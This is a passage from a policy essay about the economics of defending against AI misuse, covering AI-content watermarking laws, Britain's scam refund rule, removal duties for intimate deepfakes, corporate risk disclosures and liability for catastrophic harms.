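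Publishers that want to prove their own work is genuine have the strongest motive to adopt signing first. A government department or news agency can sign what it releases and tell its audience to check it on the organisation's own website, where nobody strips the provenance record. The check then doesn't depend on a platform preserving the record, which may be why organisations that fear impersonation are running trials while most photographs remain unsigned.

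### Whether the law supplies the push

A legal deadline can get participants to act together when each is waiting for the others. The European Union, California and China have all set such deadlines, but they put the duties on different participants. The table lists the main duties as of early December 2026.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
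| Companies that supply generators | Machine-readable marks in images, video, audio and text | Hidden marks in images, video and audio, and a free public reader | Visible labels and marks in metadata |
| Platforms | No separate duty to read or keep marks under Article 50 | From January 2027, must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | Must check metadata and label what they find |
| Camera and phone makers | None under Article 50 | From January 2028, must offer signing on new devices | None under the labelling rules |

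Under Article 50 of Europe's AI Act, companies that supply generators must mark the output, and organisations that use generators to make deepfakes must tell viewers. The act exempts systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave suppliers whose systems were on the market before August four extra months, until 2 December, to add marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

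The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June, fills in the technical detail and offers companies that sign it a simpler way to show that they comply. It calls for both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC notes that C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the metadata requirement, although the code doesn't name it. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone for text. According to the law firm Freshfields, passages under 200 tokens need no watermark, which fits the arithmetic above. The final version also softened an earlier requirement for a watermark that anyone could read, which would have helped a single detection tool work across many generators.

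CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) reports that about 190 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the code by the end of July. By Indicator's count, only 82 of them signed the part that commits companies to building a reader.

California's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to offer a free reader. The state attorney general and local government lawyers can enforce it, notes Gonzalez in Compliance Week, and Washington state plans similar requirements from January 2027. California's fine is $5,000 for each violation, counted daily. If a court treated a missing reader as one violation a day, a company without one would owe about $1.8 million a year. A European fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be €3 billion for a company with a turnover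 of €100 billion.

From the start, China's rules extended to platforms, where the American reporters found so many failures. A platform must check whether an uploaded file's metadata contains an AI mark, and tell viewers if it does. If there is no mark but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform finds traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

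Companies responded to the European deadlines. Anthropic signed the code and began marking Claude's output worldwide in August (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said in October that it would watermark text and code, but only for output generated in the EU (Bonk, 2026). How far a European rule protects people elsewhere therefore depends partly on whether a company finds it easier to run one system or two. Meta and TikTok also launched their public readers that summer. EBU Spotlight suggests the American midterm elections were another motive, so the law may not explain all of these changes, but voluntary promises made in 2024 had produced much less.

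Compliance was patchy at first. Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 large suppliers for a census that Indicator published on 12 August. Seven had no dedicated public reader, and only one of the other six had a reader that recognised every image from its own company's generator. The test came within days of the deadline, and systems already on the market in Europe still had until December, so the results are better evidence of how ready suppliers were than of lasting defiance. It is more worrying that five companies with working products and advance notice couldn't reliably recognise their own images.

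On the day the European grace period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large companies were still struggling to let the public check whether text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, was pleased that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective way to use the watermarks.

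Enforcement has barely started. Poland opened the EU's first national AI enforcement office on 28 October, while common technical standards for marking content and for making detection tools compatible were still unfinished in December, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). Article 50 requires marks to be effective, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. Without an agreed test, however, an inspector can easily see whether a mark is present but has much more trouble showing that it is too weak. A company then has reason to choose the cheapest mark that passes, just as engineers improved scrubbers only in the ways the rule rewarded. A test that cropped and compressed each image before trying to read the mark would give companies a reason to choose a better one.

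Marking rules can't stop a criminal from running open-source software at home and removing the part that adds the mark. Commercial products had gaps too. In October 2025, The Washington Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. Marking laws can reduce confusion about the large volume of AI content that people make with ordinary products and share without intending to deceive. They help against deliberate fraud mainly by making signed, genuine material more common.

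California's requirement for camera and phone makers addresses that most directly, but it will take years to have much effect. If every phone sold from January 2028 signed its pictures, and people replaced their phones every four years on average, at an even rate, half the phones in use would sign pictures by early 2030, about nine years after companies founded the C2PA coalition.

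## Harms for which market demand for protection is weak

Signed photographs have spread slowly, partly because the viewers who benefit from them pay neither the camera makers nor the platforms. How much the same problem holds back defences against other harms depends partly on who bears the loss, whether they can pay for protection, whether they can judge if it works, and whether a warning, such as a run of smaller losses, comes before the worst damage.

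A factory owner facing higher fuel prices meets all four conditions. The owner pays the fuel bill, has revenue to spend on a better furnace, can meter the fuel it burns, and is reminded of the higher price by every bill. Popp's elasticities describe markets with buyers like this, but victims of AI misuse often meet these conditions less well.

### Payment fraud and the British refund rule

Payment fraud is the harm most like a fuel bill, because victims lose money rather than something harder to value, small frauds usually come before large ones, and banks can afford protection and test it on their own records. But banks may not bear the loss. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks a customer into sending the money, so the bank can argue that it only followed instructions.

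Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) shows how liability for fraud affected banks' security. When customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks had less fraud even though they spent less on security.

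Britain has shifted losses from APP scams onto banks and other payment firms. Since October 2024, they have had to refund victims up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who took too little care, but can do neither if a customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities, so a company as large as Arup would get nothing. It excludes payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges.

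The rule's biggest change was to make the receiving bank pay half of the reimbursement. A criminal needs an account to collect the money, but before the rule, the bank holding that account generally paid nothing when another bank's customer lost their savings. The customer's loss was therefore an externality for the receiving bank.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which made the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Frontier compared scams from April to December 2023 with those in the first year of the rule, and found that their value had fallen by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. The share of losses refunded to victims rose from 54 to 65 per cent. Banks were refunding a larger share of smaller losses, so their total refund bill stayed the same and customers received the whole benefit of the fall.

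Whether the rule was worth its cost depends on scams that the evaluation could not fully measure:

| Effect of the rule | Estimated value per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in the scams measured | +£73m |
| Fall in scams that victims had not yet reported, if they followed the same pattern | +£18m |
| Firms' extra spending on prevention and administration | −£44m to −£56m |
| Rise in scams paid to foreign accounts, if the rule caused all of it | −£39m |
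| Net effect | −£4m to +£8m |

Frontier thinks the rule's true effect is probably positive, because scams would likely have increased without it as criminals got better AI tools. That is plausible, but nobody can check it, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group.

Differences between firms offer some evidence that the rule reduced fraud. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by 23 per cent at most. Some of this would have happened anyway, since firms with unusually high rates in one period tend to have more typical rates in the next. But one firm that had not signed the earlier voluntary refund code told Frontier that its chief executive had led a review of its controls. It then built new fraud models and began to hold risky payments for checking. The firm called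 the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

The PSR had also begun to publish the large banks' fraud and refund figures. Frontier found little sign that this changed what banks spent or where customers banked. Having to pay seems to have affected banks more than publication of these figures did, which is consistent with the weak effect of breach-notification laws on software updates.

Other figures appear to contradict the fall. Britain's losses to APP fraud rose by 19 per cent to £576.4 million in 2025, Seers reported for Reuters, citing the banks' trade body, UK Finance. The figures differ mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when a firm closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 claims probably concern scams that happened before the rule. Because of the same delay, Frontier can't yet tell whether investment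 scams have fallen.

Some fraud seems to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on payments to foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rule. Romero-Moreno proposes building identity checks into the message format that banks use for payments, so that banks could block transfers involving countries without adequate checks. This might stop fraudsters from using foreign accounts, but it would also stop honest people from sending money to relatives in those countries.

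Frontier found no evidence for critics' prediction that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless, and firms rejected only about 3 per cent of claims for lack of care. However, only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed, so the prediction hasn't been fully tested.

The rule also appears to have increased demand for new defences. Twelve of the 23 firms that supplied data had used outside anti-fraud providers since 2023, and the founder of one anti-fraud company said the banks' liability now featured in pitches to investors. Most of Frontier's interviewees thought the rule had sped up spending that firms already planned. The rule applies whether or not the criminal used AI, and lets each bank choose between a voice detector, a payment delay and a phone call.

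Many scams still begin on the services of companies that pay nothing towards the losses. Online platforms are the starting point for 69 per cent of APP scams and 30 per cent of the money lost, while calls and texts account for another 12 per cent of scams and 31 per cent of losses. In UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the banks call on Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, to place its strongest duties on the largest platforms. The banks have an obvious interest in sharing the bill, but they also have a point, because a platform that removes one fraudulent advertisement protects everybody who would have seen it, while a bank has to stop each payment separately.

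### Buyers who can't tell good protection from bad

Buyers with money and motive also need to be able to recognise a good product. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains why, using second-hand cars, and the same reasoning applies to detectors. Suppose half of the detectors on sale are good and half are poor. A good detector is worth £100,000 to the buyer and costs £70,000 to supply, while a poor one is worth £20,000 and costs £10,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, £60,000. Sellers of good detectors would lose money at that price, so they leave, even though each good detector is worth £30,000 more to the buyer than it costs to supply. Buyers realise that only poor detectors remain and offer £20,000.

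Anderson applied Akerlof's argument to computer security, whose quality may be even harder to judge than a car's. The owner of a bad car finds out when it breaks down, but a bank may not notice that its detector no longer recognises new fakes, because the number of alarms may barely fall.

Frightened individuals are the worst placed to buy effective protection. In October 2026, a US court temporarily halted Digital Forensics Corporation's business at the request of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. The company sold help to victims of sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim pays. The FTC (2026) alleges that the company misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. According to *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026), it charged thousands of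 dollars without providing the promised services and used deceptive practices with customer reviews. The court has yet to decide the case. If the allegations are true, victims were willing and able to pay for protection but got very little for their money.

Public tests of detectors would help organisations that can interpret the results. For everyone else, having a more expert buyer choose may work better. The British refund rule does this indirectly by giving banks, which can compare tools on thousands of past frauds, a reason to choose well for their customers. An insurer that covers many firms against payment fraud could do the same for companies, by learning from claims which precautions work and charging less to firms that call back to confirm a request before paying.

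### Intimate images and the 48-hour rule

A person who appears in a sexual deepfake bears most of the harm but can buy very little protection, however rich they are, because the defence has to work on platforms that other people own. The platforms could install filters, but they have less reason to because they don't suffer the harm.

The best recent figures cover only part of the problem. They come from Report Remove, a service through which under-18s in Britain can report sexual images of themselves. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assess the images. In 2025 they confirmed 221 reports that contained suspected faked images and met the legal threshold for child sexual abuse material, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. In the first half of 2026 they confirmed 268, a monthly rate about 2.4 times that of 2025. The count includes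 fakes made with ordinary editing software and depends on children knowing that the service exists.

The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. A year later, on 19 May 2026, it began requiring websites and apps that host users' content to provide a way to request removal, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The week before the deadline, the FTC (2026) reminded 15 large companies of their duties, and it opened a website for complaints against platforms that fail to comply. It also sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites, whose software turns a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).

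The Act gives platforms a financial reason to respond to removal requests, where they had little before. A violation can cost $53,088, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick. The Act also protects platforms that follow its process from claims over what they remove, even if the image turns out to be lawful, according to another law firm, ZwillGen. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of being valid, ignoring it carries an expected penalty of about $530, assuming that the FTC catches every violation. Few posts earn a platform that much, so platforms will tend to remove anything doubtful. This helps victims, but it also makes it easier to get a lawful picture removed with a false request.

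Victims still have to find the image, request its removal and wait up to two days while other people copy it. Someone whose image is on 20 websites may have to make 20 requests. If a platform doesn't respond, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises victims to report the platform to the agency.

Shared image-matching reduces this work. It uses a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when somebody crops or compresses the picture, unlike the hash that protects a signed photograph. StopNCII, a free service from the British online safety charity SWGfL, lets an adult create a hash of an intimate image on their own phone or computer. The image stays on that device, and participating platforms receive only the hash, which they can compare with new uploads.

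By November 2025 StopNCII.org was protecting two million images, 97 per cent more than in 2024, and had supported over 785,000 cases, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). These totals include real images as well as fakes, so they are a better measure of demand for protection than of AI misuse. Meta announced at the time that it would soon share hashes of the images it had removed, according to SWGfL. One successful report on Instagram could then block the same picture on other companies' platforms.

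Hash matching was well established before lawmakers turned to deepfakes. IWF's *All-time hash data* lists more than 3.2 million hashes of criminal images of children, which platforms can use to block known material. Platforms had not widely adopted the method to protect adult victims, but regulation is now changing that in Britain. In May, Ofcom recommended that certain sites and apps match uploads against a database such as StopNCII (*Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images*, 2026). A government statement to Parliament on 1 June, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), allowed "demonstrably equivalent tools" instead. Ofcom expected the measure to take effect in the autumn, nearly five years after StopNCII's launch.

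Hash matching can't stop the first upload of an image that nobody has reported. Even after an image is reported, a nudify program can quickly make another fake from the same photograph, and the first image's hash may not match it. Victims of sextortion sometimes know about an image before anyone publishes it and can protect themselves in time. Many other victims learn of a fake only after classmates or colleagues have seen it.

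### Does harm to others become a risk to the firm?

A defender of markets could reply that lawsuits, fines and departing customers will eventually make companies pay for other people's losses. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this claim in *Whose Risks Count?*. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. If a kind of harm to others regularly cost companies money, their filings should mention it.

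Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the systems involved. They used AI models to sort the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, and the models' labels closely matched those of human coders on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed both before and after the event. The researchers counted an incident as missed if neither filing mentioned its type of risk.

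| Type of incident | Share missed |
|---|---|
| AI systems that failed, made errors or came under attack | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| Privacy, discrimination, toxic content, employment and unsafe use | 55–64% |
| Social harms: disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and concentration of power | 98% |

The gap appears within individual companies, so it isn't simply a difference between careful and careless ones. Alphabet had mentioned the relevant risk in its filings before 66 per cent of its system failures, but before none of its social harms. The figures were 60 and 0 per cent at Microsoft, and 61 and 4 per cent at Meta.

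Companies seem to respond once somebody can make them pay for the harm. Before 2024, filings missed 85 per cent of incidents that demeaned a social group, but they have missed only 3 per cent since then. For social harms, the share missed fell only from 99 to 96 per cent. Disinformation harms the public at large, so an individual rarely has a claim against the company.

Fraud falls in between. Allmendinger and colleagues say it behaves like a harm to others, because outsiders usually commit it, for instance with deepfake advertisements on Facebook, and the people they cheat bear the loss. But in their data, company filings omitted fraud less often than privacy or discrimination. Companies that hadn't mentioned fraud before an incident did so afterwards in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for all incidents.

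A mention in a filing is weak evidence that a company is doing anything about the risk. Only 1 per cent of the incidents led to a revision that referred to the product, technology or harm involved. The study also can't show whether a harm missing from the filings cost the company nothing or caused a loss it failed to report. It leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Even so, the filings barely mention social harms, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that other people's losses soon become losses for the company.

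Rules for reporting security flaws follow a similar pattern. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. More than a third gave outside researchers no established way to report a flaw, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that dealt with AI flaws, 90 per cent accepted reports of model extraction, in which somebody copies the company's model. Only 45 per cent accepted reports of harmful output, and 27 per cent accepted jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safety rules. Companies may have a practical reason to exclude jailbreaks, which can be hard to fix with a single update. But they are still most willing to pay or thank people for finding the flaw that threatens their own property.

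### Political deception and doubt about real evidence

A politician can pay someone to look for fakes, and TikTok now gives some public figures a tool for finding them. The wider harm falls on voters, who may choose differently because they believe something that never happened. Each voter loses too little to make buying protection worthwhile, and would benefit without paying if someone else bought it.

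Suppose a service that checks political recordings costs £10 million a year and is worth £1 to each of 40 million voters. The benefit is four times the cost, but voters who don't pay benefit too. If everyone waits for someone else to pay, nobody provides the service. A tax of 25p per voter would cover the cost and leave each voter 75p better off.

Market demand is also weak for protection against false claims that real evidence is fake. A politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake, an advantage that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". The best protection is to authenticate the recording before anybody disputes it. The photographer or witness has to do this, but most of the benefit goes to people who will need to trust the recording later. Honest speakers already suffer some of the harm, judging by the distrust of real voices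 that Müller and Choong measured.

Government purchasing addresses this failure better than liability does, because no particular voter can prove a loss. But a government that pays for verdicts on political recordings may favour its own side. It would be safer to fund tools that any party can use, such as signing software, public archives of original recordings and independent tests of detectors, and let journalists and courts judge particular clips. Charitable foundations could pay for some of this work, although voters may distrust donors as much as they distrust ministers.

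Parties and platforms will probably get some warning of election fakes, because small ones circulate long before the vote. That lets them prepare for the general problem, but the warning may not be much use against a convincing fake released the day before, when there is little time to correct it. A country also can't undo the harm the way a bank can refund a customer's loss from fraud.

### Catastrophes with no earlier losses

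Even if the law makes the responsible company pay for all the damage from a very rare disaster, such as a biological attack planned with the help of AI, the company has too little reason to prevent the disaster. As Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a company can't pay more than it owns, so it treats any larger loss as if it were equal to its total wealth.

In an invented example, a company worth £2 billion sells a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does £200 billion of damage. The expected damage is £200 million a year, but the company's expected liability is only £2 million because it cannot pay more than it is worth. A safeguard that costs £20 million a year and halves the chance of an attack would reduce expected damage by £100 million but expected liability by only £1 million, so the company has no financial reason to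 buy it. A company worth ten times as much would save only £10 million, half the cost of the safeguard. A real company would probably also struggle to avoid blame, and its managers may care about the victims, but the financial case for the safeguard would still be weak.

Insurance can only partly close this gap. A firm gains little by insuring against losses it could never have paid itself, so few would buy enough cover voluntarily. If the government made cover compulsory, an insurer with money at stake could inspect the firm and charge it more if its safeguards were weak. That works only if the insurer can judge the safeguards. Otherwise the firm pays the same premium however careful it is, and its own wealth is no longer at risk. Insurers also have no past attacks on which to base a price, and a £200 billion loss could bankrupt them too, so the state would have to bear the largest losses.

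Possible victims also demand less protection when they haven't yet suffered losses, much as they did before the disasters that Miao and Popp studied. They can easily put off the purchase, and a minister gets little credit for preventing an attack that nobody saw coming.

Governments are still the most plausible buyers. They can tax everyone who would benefit, and they can commit to buying a defence before it exists, as they did with vaccines. Donors can act sooner because they don't need to persuade voters or show a profit. They may be particularly useful for funding early research, where a few million pounds can be enough to find out whether an idea deserves a large public order. But they usually can't pay to put the resulting defence in every hospital and school, so their work eventually has to attract public money.

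### Choosing which defences to support

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a general case for this kind of support in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Buterin argues that the pursuit of profit won't reliably favour technologies that make it easier to protect people over those that make it easier to attack them, so society should deliberately speed up the protective ones. Buterin's examples include better air filtering, more secure software and tools that help people judge disputed claims.

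Defences such as air filters work even against people who ignore the law. A ban on a dangerous model has to reach everyone who might copy it, and enforcing the ban may require a powerful authority that could abuse its position. Air filters need no such authority. They remove natural viruses as well as engineered ones, so they have some value even to a school or office that thinks an attack very unlikely, and demand for them depends less on warnings of an attack.

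The argument is weaker where attackers keep an advantage however much defenders spend, as when a defence has to cover every city but an attacker may need to succeed only once. Supporters of tighter limits on dangerous AI models can fairly reply that filters and vaccines take years to deploy, and that restricting access could give defenders some of that time. In later writing, Buterin also supports liability rules and a way to slow AI development temporarily in an emergency, so building defences and restricting AI can be compatible.

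A more practical objection is that public money may support the wrong tool, whose maker would then lobby to keep the subsidy. The British refund rule largely avoids this risk because each bank chooses its own protection and bears the loss when that protection fails. Where no firm can bear the loss, governments can still copy part of this approach by paying for results rather than for a particular method.

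Support for defence can also help attackers. The generator in a generative adversarial network learns by competing with a second model that tries to spot its fakes, as Romero-Moreno describes. An attacker could train a generator against a subsidised public detector in the same way. Vaccine research may require work with the dangerous organism, or involve publishing details that somebody could misuse.

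These risks differ greatly between defences. Calling back on a known number still works when a criminal knows the bank's procedure, and an air filter still works when an attacker knows its design, but a detector loses value as attackers learn how it works. Funders should therefore generally prefer defences that attackers gain little from studying. Detectors may still deserve support where nothing better exists, but with restricted access to the newest versions and money set aside for retraining.

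The table compares the four harms and pairs each with the support that seems to fit it best.

| Harm | Who bears the loss? | Can they pay for protection? | Can they judge its quality? | Does a warning come first? | Most suitable support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | Customers, and banks where they must give refunds | Banks can, but many customers can't | Banks can test tools, but customers mostly can't | Usually, because small frauds come before large ones | Liability for banks, and for the platforms where scams begin |
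| Intimate-image abuse | Mainly the person shown | Rarely, because the defence must work on other companies' platforms | Rarely | Sometimes a threat, but often only the published image | Removal duties with penalties, and shared image-matching run by charities |
| Political deception and doubt about real evidence | Voters and honest speakers | Together through taxes, but each has a reason to let others pay | Only with independent tests | Often, but a late fake leaves no time to respond | Public or charitable funding for tools that any party can use |
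| Biological attack | The public, beyond what the company responsible can pay | Governments can | Specialists can test some defences, but not against every possible attack | Not reliably | Early philanthropy, public purchase, and compulsory insurance where insurers can judge safeguards |
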